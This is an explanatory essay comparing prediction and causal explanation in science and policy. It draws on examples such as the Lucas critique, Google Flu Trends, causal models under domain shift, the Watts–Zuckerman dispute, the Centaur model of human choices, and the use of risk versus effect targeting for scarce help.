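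Deutsch's example of a bad theory, that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, passes Yudkowsky's test because it makes a clear prediction. But nobody bothers to check it, because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold. The two demands are compatible, since a theory can both predict something, as Yudkowsky requires, and give people a reason to take the prediction seriously, as Deutsch requires.

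Writers disagree about whether understanding serves prediction or prediction serves understanding. Deutsch thinks that calling prediction the purpose of science is like calling burning fuel the purpose of a spaceship. Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, proposes instead that understanding exists for the sake of prediction. She argues that the skills involved in understanding must have some purpose beyond understanding itself, or they would be useless to someone who already understood everything. Such a person would still benefit from making predictions.

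A decision-maker does not need to settle that dispute, because explanations help predict cases that experience alone does not cover. Someone who has often watched the cups-and-balls trick can predict that the balls will vanish, but they would need to know how the trick works to predict what would happen if the cups were made of glass.

### When people respond to a policy

The economist Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to government policy in 1976. Economists were estimating relationships from past data and using them to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that those relationships depended on what people expected the government to do. A new policy would change people's expectations and behaviour, so the old relationships would no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

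Suppose that unemployment in some country follows this rule, with all figures in percentages:

Unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, so people expect 2%. In years when it happened to reach 4%, unemployment fell from 5% to 4%, because firms mistook the general rise in prices for greater demand for their own products and hired more workers. An economist who sees only inflation and unemployment finds a reliable pattern, and forecasts that permanent inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. The government tries this and it works for a while, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. The pattern was good for forecasting only as long as the government did not try to exploit it.

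The economist in this example knew of a real cause, since unexpected inflation does reduce unemployment, but did not know that its effect depended on expectations, which the policy would change. The mistake was therefore more than confusing association with causation. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that a change of policy would not affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The example makes the fourth premise more demanding, because a decision-maker needs to know which causes will keep working after she acts, not just which have worked so far.

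Lenders have a similar problem. If a bank lends to people who show some sign of being reliable, applicants have a reason to acquire the sign without becoming more reliable. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Günlük and colleagues (2026) proved that a decision rule that uses only causes of the outcome makes the fewest possible errors once people have adapted enough, provided that the random variation in the data stays within certain limits. Without that condition, such a rule may or may not do better, because it gives up any information in the other features. They tested these results only on synthetic data.

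### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known forecast that failed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes how Google compared 50 million common search queries with past CDC figures and built its model from the 45 that matched best. The method required no theory of why people searched for those terms.

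*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes two serious failures. In 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic. After Google recalibrated it, it estimated the second wave better. Then, in the winter of 2012–13, it greatly overestimated flu-like illness and put the peak three weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) cites a report in *Nature* that Google's estimates had reached more than double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

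Researchers have suggested several plausible causes for the errors of 2012–13, but how much each contributed is less certain. Google's method of choosing queries was risky from the start. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* points out that the CDC series had only a little over 1,000 data points, so a search through 50 million terms was certain to pick up some false matches. News coverage of flu may also have led healthy people to search for it, and the system could not separate flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Its estimates had a 0.97 correlation with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness in one season, but *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* found a correlation of only 0.72 with laboratory tests for flu over five seasons. Lazer and colleagues also blame changes to the search engine and to how people used it.

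There is firmer evidence that Google could have avoided most of the error by correcting its estimates against recent official data. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) reduced the error by 44% over five flu seasons, and by 80% in 2012–13, using a statistical correction based on the previous three weeks of official figures and Google estimates. Lazer and colleagues had also concluded that the large errors were mostly avoidable.

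Google Flu Trends therefore supports the premise that associations may fail when circumstances change, but it doesn't show that only knowledge of causes can help. Correcting its forecasts required newer data, not an explanation of what had gone wrong. This remedy works when the true figures arrive soon after each forecast and a few weeks of error do little harm. A government deciding on a single large reform has no such series of errors to learn from.

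### Testing causal models on new populations

If causal relationships hold up better than other associations when conditions change, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy when it is applied to a new population. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, including predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed, who votes and which patients die in hospital. They divided each dataset into populations (by race in the diabetes task, for example), then built models on some and tested them on others.

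For each task, they used published research to sort the features. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as clear causes. Obesity and diet were arguable causes, because diabetes can also affect a person's weight and eating habits. They treated high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes. They then compared models that used only the clear causes, models that also used the arguable causes, and models that used every available feature. The main results came from about 42,000 models.

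In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original and the new populations. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy when moved to the new populations than the models that used only clear causes. The clear-cause models did better on this measure in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with features that were probably effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy in new populations. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models that used the arguable causes.

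The comparison with clear causes is rather harsh on causal models, because Nastl and Hardt were cautious about which features they counted as clear causes. For hospital deaths, they accepted only five of 7,491. In seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to clear causes did little more than predict the more common outcome. The comparison with arguable causes is fairer. Those models lost accuracy in new populations, but the loss was usually indistinguishable from that of models using every feature. The study is therefore better evidence that causal models have no special advantage in new populations than that causes are especially unreliable there.

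Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the supposed causes had not behaved as causes should. In three tasks with especially large gaps between the models, several features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled as causes, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between populations. That relationship hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that Nastl and Hardt had either mislabelled some features or missed hidden factors that affected both the features and the outcome.

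*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) also gives hidden factors as an explanation. If a hidden factor differs between populations, even the relationship between a true cause and the outcome can appear to change, and a feature that is not a cause may improve the forecast by standing in for the hidden factor. In the paper's own comparison, a model made of many decision trees was right for 69.9% of cases in new populations when it used only clear causes, 76.7% with arguable causes added, and 77.0% with every feature. A neural network did slightly better with the arguable causes (73.8%) than with every feature (73.3%). Most of the improvement therefore came from including more possible causes, and features that were clearly not causes added little.

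These replies defend the theory but make it harder to use. The theory guarantees stability only if the model includes all the direct causes of the outcome and those causes work the same way in both places. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary datasets meet those conditions, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They also note that social scientists seldom expect a cause to have the same effect everywhere. Smaller classes improved pupils' results in Tennessee, for instance, but did much less in California. A decision-maker who learns that a feature is a cause still has to find out whether it works the same way where she is.

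In simulations, using only causes helps when other correlations in the training data change. In one from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape determines its category, while its colour matches the category 98% of the time in the training data but only 2% of the time in the test. An ordinary model was right about 99% of the time in training but only 14% in the test. A model that used shape alone was right about 85% of the time in both.

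The simulation reverses the misleading cue almost completely, and real changes are often milder. A feature can also be stable without being a cause. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an invented example in which a model that uses only direct causes is wrong 20% of the time in every population. Adding another feature cuts the error to 1% and 4% in the two training populations but raises it to 49% in a new one. A third model uses only an effect of the outcome and makes few errors anywhere, because the outcome produces that effect in the same way in every population.

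Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when partial knowledge of causes improves a forecast for a new population. One of their examples is skin cancer. A model could use only the causes of the disease, or it could also use a symptom that may or may not look the same in people with a different skin tone. A few cases from the new population can help decide between them. With M candidate models and n such cases, causal knowledge reliably helps only if the best candidate's expected squared error is lower than the others' by at least roughly:

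(log M) / n

With ten times as many cases, a gap one-tenth the size is enough. This result applies to linear models and assumes plenty of data from the original population. Large changes in how the data arise tend to produce large gaps between the candidates, so knowledge of causes is most useful when the new population is very different from the original. If the gaps are too small, no method can reliably use that knowledge.

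All of this concerns applying a forecast to a new population, which is different from changing the features it uses. High blood pressure may help a clinic find people with undiagnosed diabetes in a town it has never served. But if diabetes causes the high blood pressure, as Nastl and Hardt assume, a drug that lowers blood pressure will not cure the diabetes. Nobody changed a feature and then measured the outcome in any of their 16 tasks, so their results cannot show whether the more accurate models would also be better for deciding what to change.

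## The argument that prediction is the test and often the better goal

People need to know that something is a cause before they can act on it as one. They often accept an explanation because it makes sense, but they can make sense of almost anything once it has happened. Supporters of prediction propose a harder test, in which an explanation must correctly predict something that nobody used to build it. Some also think that accurate prediction is often the better goal in itself, since a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast.

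### Must a theory's assumptions be true?

The best-known defence of this position in social science is Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Economists often assume that firms maximise their profits, and critics object that real managers make no such calculation. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by whether it correctly predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions describe reality. He also held that the most important theories have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions, because a theory that predicts a great deal from very little has to leave out most of the detail.

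Friedman's example, in a passage that the economics website Evonomics quotes, is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls and does the sums almost instantly. Nobody has to believe that he really does this. Friedman was confident in the assumption because he thought that a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

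The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) raises a standard objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, where he compares a theory to a used car. A buyer wants a car that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, so by Friedman's reasoning she need only take it for a road test, without looking at the engine. But she is buying the car for journeys she hasn't made yet, and a mechanic may find a worn brake pipe that an afternoon's drive might not reveal. Economists likewise want to use theories in new circumstances, and checking a theory's assumptions helps them judge whether it will still work. For example, an economist who had checked what the earlier inflation forecast assumed about people's expectations might have seen that it would fail.

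Hausman's objection is compatible with valuing prediction, since the buyer looks at the engine to predict how the car will run. It counts only against the idea that past predictions are the only evidence worth having, which Friedman may not have held consistently. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, describes Friedman's essay as ambiguous and inconsistent, so that readers can construct several different positions from it.

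### Making sense of behaviour and finding its causes

In *Common sense and sociological explanations*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2014) criticized explanations that look obviously true. He argued that sociologists say they are looking for causes but accept explanations because they make sense. Sociologists explain actions by people's intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities, much as everyone does in daily life.

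Watts thinks they do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place. When researchers discovered that some American teachers had altered their pupils' test answers, for example, they could make sense of the cheating by imagining a badly paid teacher who thought she would get away with it. This works well enough with friends and colleagues, because we know them, see them in the same settings every day, and soon find out when we have misjudged them. But sociologists mostly study strangers in unfamiliar situations and seldom get such quick feedback.

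People also leave things out when they imagine a choice. In one experiment, shoppers bought more German wine when the shop played German music, but few people imagining that choice would think to include the music. Watts argues that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

Watts uses a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter to illustrate a different problem, that of explaining what crowds do. Suppose each of 100 people will riot once enough others are rioting. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone. Newspapers would report an angry mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, but 99 of the 100 people are the same in both, so it would be wrong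 to explain the difference by the mood of the crowd.

Later events can also change what there is to explain. Historians may describe the invention of HTML, the language of web pages, as the invention of the Web. Nobody could have described it that way at the time, because its importance depended on the browsers, search engines and online shops that came later. So an explanation that seems inevitable in hindsight can have been impossible to give beforehand.

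Watts recommends experiments where they are possible, and careful statistical estimates of causal effects where they are not. For many questions in sociology neither will do, so he also proposes a simpler test:

1. Build an explanation from some cases.
2. Use it to predict another case of the same kind, which played no part in building it.
3. Check the prediction.

Watts uses "prediction" broadly. The new case can be in the past, and the prediction can be a probability or a general pattern. In an online experiment with more than 14,000 participants, he and two colleagues tested what happens when people can see which songs others have downloaded. They correctly predicted that the most popular songs would pull further ahead of the rest, and that it would become harder to foresee which songs those would be. They didn't try to predict which songs would become popular.

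By this standard, syphilis counts as an explanation of paresis because it makes paresis more likely. Watts can therefore demand prediction without returning to the strict symmetry thesis.

Watts argues that a causal explanation must predict new cases, but that accurate prediction alone does not prove a cause. For example, the type of school a child attends may predict her later income only because richer parents choose certain schools. In *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality*, Watts, Beck and colleagues add that causal claims imply predictions whether or not researchers spell them out, so it is fair to hold researchers to those predictions.

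Watts expects explanations that survive such tests to be less satisfying. One of his examples is a study by Brand and Xie of how much attending college raises people's earnings. Using one national dataset and one from Wisconsin, they concluded that the people who gain most from college are those least likely to go. But the evidence was strong only for men in the national data and women in Wisconsin, and the effect was close to zero for the other two groups. A researcher with only one of the datasets could have confidently explained why the pattern holds for one sex. Watts thinks the only firm conclusion from both datasets is that there is little evidence for the opposite pattern, in which the people most likely to attend gain most.

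### A defence of interpretive understanding

Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, defended the kind of sociology that Watts had criticised. *Verstehen* is Max Weber's word for interpretive understanding, and they took Watts to mean that pursuing it was a waste of time. They argued that he had shown only that understanding people's reasons is not enough to establish a cause, which leaves open whether it helps. A purely statistical model can also fit its data by luck. They thought an explanation based on people's reasons has to meet an extra requirement, because it must also be plausible that people would act that way.

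Their best evidence comes from psychology. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have divided strangers into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they prefer the painter Klee or Kandinsky. People then favour members of their own group, which looked like an automatic bias. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues noted that participants knew almost nothing about one another except who was in which group, and knew that everyone else knew this too. It is then reasonable to guess that people will cooperate within groups, and to want a good reputation in one's own. The researchers predicted that the favouritism would disappear if participants knew their own group but group membership was not common knowledge, and their experiment found that it did.

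Turco and Zuckerman also defend ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods with the people they study. The sociologist Harel Shapira camped with the Minutemen, volunteers who patrolled the US–Mexico border looking for illegal immigrants and rarely found any. He concluded that politics alone did not explain why they kept coming back. Most were veterans who missed military life, and the patrols gave them some of it back. Turco and Zuckerman predict from this that a movement will recruit veterans more successfully if its activities resemble military service. They don't report a test of this prediction, so the example shows only that ethnography can produce testable predictions.

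Turco and Zuckerman then turned to Watts's own music experiment. His listeners were anonymous, so nobody had a reason to drop a song for being too popular. Songs that took an early lead kept it. In real life fashions change, partly because people want to stand out. Turco and Zuckerman thought the experimenters would have noticed this limit if they had considered the listeners' point of view.

Watts replied that much of the dispute was a misunderstanding, and that he should have told sociologists to rely less on understandability "when evaluating" explanations. He did not object to using it to come up with explanations. One of his own mathematical models of social networks began when he moved from Australia to Cornell University and noticed that he had become a link between two distant groups of friends.

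But Watts gave an example of intuition going wrong. Turco and Zuckerman had claimed that, by imagining ourselves in people's places, we can tell which of two models of group behaviour to use. They thought contributions to a public good suited a model in which an activity never loses its appeal as more people take it up, and fashion suited one in which an activity can become too popular. Watts pointed to mathematical work showing that popularity can have either effect in both settings, depending on the details. For instance, a villager might stop giving to a fund for a new roof once it seems to have enough money without her.

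Watts also compared two ways to explain the Beatles' success. Data scientists could train a model on the sales and features of every band. He guesses that the model would account for 30–40% of the variation in sales, and that the most useful feature would be having a single star (usually the lead singer), which the Beatles lacked. A cultural historian could tell a much richer story about the band's early years in Liverpool, the baby boomers' new wealth and a country grieving for President Kennedy. But a story with so many details and only one outcome to explain can hardly fail to fit.

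Watts concludes that the historian's explanation "cannot be causal", because nobody can observe what would have happened without those factors. This goes too far, because a cause makes a difference whether or not anyone can check, and Kennedy's death may have helped the Beatles. The argument does show that we have little reason to believe this story over many others, so a record company would have reason to worry about using it to choose its next band.

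The Yamagishi experiments support both sides. Thinking about the participants' situation suggested the explanation, but the reason to believe it is that its prediction came true. The two sides still disagree about how often understanding will lead to explanations that predict well. Watts expects that sociologists will increasingly have to choose between satisfying stories and tested explanations, while Turco and Zuckerman think that understanding usually makes an explanation better at predicting. In his slides *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, Watts accepts that people may value understanding for its own sake, but he objects when they offer it as evidence that an explanation is correct.

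### Models that fit only their own data

In psychology, the case for prediction became more urgent when researchers repeated many published studies and failed to get the same results. Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall responded with *Choosing prediction over explanation in psychology* (2017). The Association for Psychological Science's *Making the Case for Prediction Over Explanation* summarises their argument that each failed replication was a failed prediction, because the original model implied a result that the new study did not find. Yarkoni and Westfall blame these failures partly on psychologists' habit of shaping a model to fit the results of a single experiment.

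A model is overfitted when it fits the chance variation in its sample in addition to the real pattern. Suppose a researcher has the exam marks of four students who studied for one, two, three and four hours. She could draw the straight line closest to the four marks, or a more flexible curve that passes through all of them. A fifth student then studies for five hours and scores 63.

| Hours of study | Actual mark | Straight line | Flexible curve |
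|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52.8 | 52 |
| 2 | 58 | 55.6 | 58 |
| 3 | 56 | 58.4 | 56 |
| 4 | 62 | 61.2 | 62 |
| 5 (new student) | 63 | 64.0 | 92 |

The curve fits the first four students' marks perfectly but is off by 29 marks for the fifth, because it was fitted to every rise and dip, including those due to luck. The line misses all four of the original marks but is off by only one mark for the fifth student.

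Researchers can also overfit by trying many analyses. If a psychologist tests 20 traits that are unrelated to each other and to exam marks, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she then publishes only that result, with a plausible explanation for it, other researchers will probably fail to repeat it.

Yarkoni and Westfall recommend large datasets, methods from machine learning and tests on new data. The Association for Psychological Science illustrates the difference between explanation and prediction with two studies of Facebook. A 2010 study of about 200 people showed that profiles reveal something about their owners, since strangers' impressions of a profile correlated with its owner's personality. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues measured how well a computer could predict users' traits from their "likes".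 Using data from 58,000 users, they reported 85% accuracy in telling Democrats from Republicans.

In a comment on the summary, the philosopher Ed Erwin objected that a correct prediction supports a theory only if the prediction is risky and no equally credible rival theory makes the same one. If sailors did believe that God had put the moon there to guide them, every high tide they forecast correctly would have fitted that belief and other theories of the tides equally well.

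Nor can a test on new data tell a cause from a reliable association, so a barometer would pass.

### How predictable the same process can look

If prediction is the test, researchers also have to agree on what counts as a successful prediction. Hofman, Sharma and Watts showed how much can depend on this in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017). They took every Twitter post from February 2015 that linked to one of the 100 most popular websites and tried to predict how widely each would spread, using a simple model based on how well the same person's earlier posts had done. They kept the data and the model fixed and varied only the exact question and how they scored the answers.

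Depending on these choices, a researcher could have called the predictions "extremely accurate" or reported that the model left 60% of the variation unexplained. Hofman and colleagues stress that none of the choices was wrong in itself.

The more favorable result used AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful post above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The less favorable result used R², the share of the variation in outcome size that the model accounts for. Suppose a model forecasts 20 shares for a post that gets 2,000, and five for a post that gets three. It ranks the two posts correctly, but its forecast for the more popular one is a hundredth of the actual number. An editor who only wants to know which post to put at the top of a page could use this model, but an engineer who has to make sure the website can handle the traffic could not.

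Forecasts also improve a lot if the researcher waits to see how a post does at first. Such forecasts can help a website spot a popular post early, but they don't explain why the post took off, and they are no use to an advertiser who must choose whom to pay before anyone has posted. Hofman and colleagues complain that researchers describe both kinds of forecast, before and after posting, as predicting how posts spread.

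They suggest that researchers agree on shared tasks and measures, publish their plans in advance, and keep back some data for a single final test. They also warn that some outcomes may be impossible for any model to predict well. If success depended almost entirely on skill, anyone who could measure skill would make nearly perfect forecasts, but if it depended almost entirely on luck, even the best possible model would do no better than forecasting an average result for everyone.

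This makes a poor score hard to interpret. An explanation that accounts for 40% of the variation in success may leave out most of the causes, or it may include nearly everything except luck. Except in a few special cases, nobody knows how much of the variation is predictable. The Fragile Families Challenge, in which many teams tried to forecast the same children's lives, left a similar question unresolved. So when an explanation predicts poorly, we should rely on it less for forecasting, but we can't conclude that it names the wrong causes.

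### Using each to improve the other

Hofman and colleagues concluded that prediction and explanation are complements, a view that Hofman, Watts and several co-authors developed in 2021 in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*. According to the Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, the paper sorts research by whether it aims at explanation or prediction and whether it involves an intervention. The table applies this scheme to pupils who miss school.

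| | Nobody intervenes | Somebody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Which kinds of pupils have missed the most school? | Did absences fall because schools sent text messages to parents? |
| Prediction | Which pupils will miss the most school next term? | How far will absences fall if schools in another city send the messages? |

Hofman and his co-authors call work on the kind of question in the bottom right-hand corner integrative modelling, and say that it is rare. This kind of question is the closest to the one an official in the other city needs answered. To answer her, a researcher has to use knowledge of causes to predict an outcome nobody has seen yet, and can then check whether the prediction was right. They suggest that researchers test their models in different settings and alternate between explanatory and predictive work. This is a proposal for better research, and doesn't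 show that such predictions will usually succeed.

Douglas gives a philosophical account of why explanation and prediction help each other. She sees an explanation as a tool for making further predictions, which then test the explanation. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, the error suggested that another planet was pulling on it, which turned out to be Neptune. Mercury also strayed, but in that case the laws were wrong. A curve fitted to Uranus's past positions might have been corrected to give good forecasts, but astronomers could not have used it to work out where to look for a new planet.

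This account requires an explanation to lead to other predictions that people can check, but unlike the symmetry thesis, it does not require the explanation to predict the event it explains. Rudyard Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this test because nobody can tell what else should follow from it, such as whether other animals should be getting spots too.

Lipton argued that people should prefer the explanation that would provide the most understanding if true, even over one more likely to be true. Douglas replies that such an explanation is worth pursuing because it tends to be easier to test, but that its appeal is not evidence that it is true.

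Researchers can also start from an opaque prediction and work back to an explanation. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Chicago Booth's *What’s the Next Big Question in the Social Sciences?* describes how they trained an algorithm to predict these decisions from police photographs. Even when they gave the algorithm other information, as much as 45% of its predictive power came from the photograph alone. But they could not tell from the algorithm which features of the faces mattered.

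To find out, the researchers used a second algorithm to create pairs of artificial faces that differed only in whatever changed the first algorithm's prediction. They showed 50 pairs to each of 54 people, who learned to pick the face with the higher predicted risk of jail about two-thirds of the time. When asked what the difference was, nearly 40% said it was how well-groomed the person looked. When the researchers held grooming constant, people noticed that some faces were heavier, meaning rounder, wider or puffier. Other participants then rated real photographs for grooming and heaviness, and their ratings correlated with the first algorithm's predictions.

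These results suggest that people had identified something in the photographs that helps predict what judges do. They do not establish that judges jail people for looking unkempt, because defendants who are homeless or ill may look less well-groomed, and a judge may be responding to those circumstances instead. Researchers could test whether appearance itself affects judges' decisions by showing them the same case with different photographs. The algorithm led researchers to a possible cause they might not have thought of otherwise.

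### Centaur, a model of human choices

A recent dispute in psychology concerns Centaur, a much more ambitious predictive model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama, a large language model made by Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts what the participant will choose next.

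Binz and colleagues left some participants out of Centaur's training data. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the models psychologists had built for the task. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, altered the task's structure or used a new kind of task. Watts had called for this sort of test on new data, as had Yarkoni and Westfall.

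Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting people's choices does not explain how people make them. They tested Centaur on tasks where psychologists know the limits of human ability. Most people can repeat back about seven digits, for example, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding separately replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones. On some of these tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions well, which suggests that it was relying partly on patterns in the data rather than on the instructions.

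Friedman could answer that Centaur, like the assumption about the billiard player, only needs to predict well where people intend to use it. The digit test shows why Hausman would still want to examine how the model works. A psychologist might reasonably use Centaur to try out an experiment similar to those in its training data, but someone designing an alarm panel who used it to estimate how many warnings an operator can remember would get a dangerously wrong answer.

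Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for an explanation. In one task, people chose between two products after seeing experts' ratings. They had another language model suggest a strategy that people might be following, and turned it into a simple model. They then found choices that Centaur had predicted correctly but the simple model had missed, and used these to improve the simple model. The final version combined two rules of thumb and predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

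## Which decisions need a cause and which need only a forecast

A commuter who sees dark clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because her umbrella won't affect the weather. An official who has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which he can't learn from an ordinary weather forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) used these two imaginary cases in *Prediction Policy Problems* to argue that economists had concentrated on decisions like the official's and neglected the many that are like the commuter's.

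### Two ways an action can pay off

Kleinberg and his co-authors put the difference into an equation. Let a be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π(a, Y) the payoff, which can depend on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by:

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the value of the action when the outcome stays the same. For an umbrella it is large in a storm and small or negative on a dry day, so the commuter has to forecast Y to know its size. The rest of the equation is the value the action adds by changing the outcome, which depends on the causal effect ∂Y/∂a. That effect is zero for the commuter because an umbrella doesn't change the weather, which leaves only the prediction term. A rain dance with no direct benefits or drawbacks can be valuable only if it brings rain, so the official needs to consider only the causal term.

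Suppose carrying the umbrella costs the commuter $1 in trouble and prevents $10 in damage if it rains. She should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. She can get that chance just as well from a barometer as from a physicist, since her calculation doesn't involve the causes of rain.

Deciding whether to carry an umbrella involves one piece of causal knowledge, that umbrellas keep people dry, which everyone already has. A school, however, may not know what a new tutoring scheme will do for a particular child. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the two kinds of decision differ in how much causal understanding people already have and how much they must learn from data. A decision therefore "needs only a forecast" when people already know enough about what the action does.

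### Hip and knee replacements

The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip or knee replacement. About 500,000 people a year have the surgery through Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It costs roughly $15,000, and recovery is painful and takes months, so it only makes sense for someone who will live long enough to enjoy the result. The paper counts an operation as futile if the patient died between one and twelve months later.

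The study used the records of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010. Its model was built from 65,395 of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested on the rest. Only 4.2% of all the patients died in the period when a death meant the surgery counted as futile. The model identified a small group whose risk was far higher, so the low overall rate doesn't show that doctors were choosing patients well. Among the riskiest 1%, the death rate was 56% in the paper's text and 43.5% in its table. The lower figure fits better with the paper's statement that this 1% accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.

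Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients, starting with those at medium risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, more than three for every futile operation avoided. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does, which can't be worked out from a forecast of death.

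A forecast can settle much of this decision because the researchers could take most of the effects of surgery as known. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused some of them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might benefit most, which could have justified operating on them. Signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. If they had, doctors would also have needed to estimate how much each patient would benefit.

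Kleinberg and his co-authors give other examples of decisions they think are like choosing whether to carry an umbrella, including which restaurants to inspect and which defendants to hold in jail before trial. They also list using forecasts to find the young people at highest risk so that programmes can target them. This example fits less well, because a young person at high risk may not benefit from the programme.

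The same forecast may be enough for one decision and too little for another. US courts use forecasts of whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. Jailing defendants prevents most of this, but it greatly harms people who are legally innocent. Liu and colleagues point out that courts also use these forecasts to choose defendants for supervised release, which may mean electronic monitoring or regular meetings with a counsellor. The effects of supervised release are unclear, so a judge who knows a defendant is high-risk still doesn't know whether monitoring would change the defendant's behaviour.

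### Ranking people by risk or by effect

When help is scarce, someone has to decide who gets it. Let Y be 1 if a person has a bad outcome, such as failing a course, and 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have without help, Y(1) is the outcome with help, and X is everything the decision-maker knows about the person beforehand. Risk targeting means giving help to those most likely to have a bad outcome without it, and effect targeting means giving it to those whose outcome it would improve most:

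Risk targeting: highest E[Y(0) | X] first

Effect targeting: highest E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] first

Liu and colleagues write the effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] because they treat Y as a good outcome. When Y is a bad outcome, the formula must be E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], or the people who gain least from help will be ranked first.

Suppose a college has 100 tutoring places for 200 struggling students. Half the students are in group A, where 80% fail without tutoring and 78% fail with it. The other half are in group B, where 40% fail without tutoring and 20% fail with it.

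| Who gets the 100 places | Failures in A | Failures in B | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Group A (risk targeting) | 78 | 40 | 2 |
| Group B (effect targeting) | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Risk targeting prevents only a tenth as many failures, and the college could not fix this with better risk estimates, because its estimates for the two groups are already exactly right.

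A forecast that named individual students would help more. Suppose the college knew exactly which 120 students would fail without tutoring, 80 in A and 40 in B. If tutoring never causes anyone to fail, it would save two of the 80 and 20 of the 40. The college would prevent about 18 failures by drawing lots among the 120, because no places would go to students who were going to pass anyway. That is still slightly fewer than the 20 it could prevent by knowing only how tutoring affects each group, and no college will ever have such a forecast.

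The two rules sometimes agree. If tutoring cut every student's risk by a quarter, a student with an 80% risk would gain 20 percentage points and one with a 40% risk would gain 10, so both rules would give the first student priority. They also agree when help nearly always works, because the people who would have had the bad outcome are the ones who benefit. Liu and colleagues cite a Los Angeles project that forecasts who is likely to become homeless so that the county can offer them cash. If the payment is large enough to keep almost anyone housed, the county needs only a forecast to choose whom to help.

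### What it takes to estimate an effect

To use risk targeting, an agency needs records of people who received no help. Effect targeting is harder, because nobody can see what happens to the same person both with and without help. The agency has to compare people who got help with people who did not, and Liu and colleagues set out what has to be true for the comparison to work:

- The outcome recorded for someone who got help is the one that this kind of help would produce, so "tutoring" can't mean an hour a day for some students and an hour a month for others.
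- Helping one person doesn't change another person's outcome.
- Every kind of person had some chance of getting help and some chance of not getting it.
- Among people who look the same in the records, who got help was as good as random.

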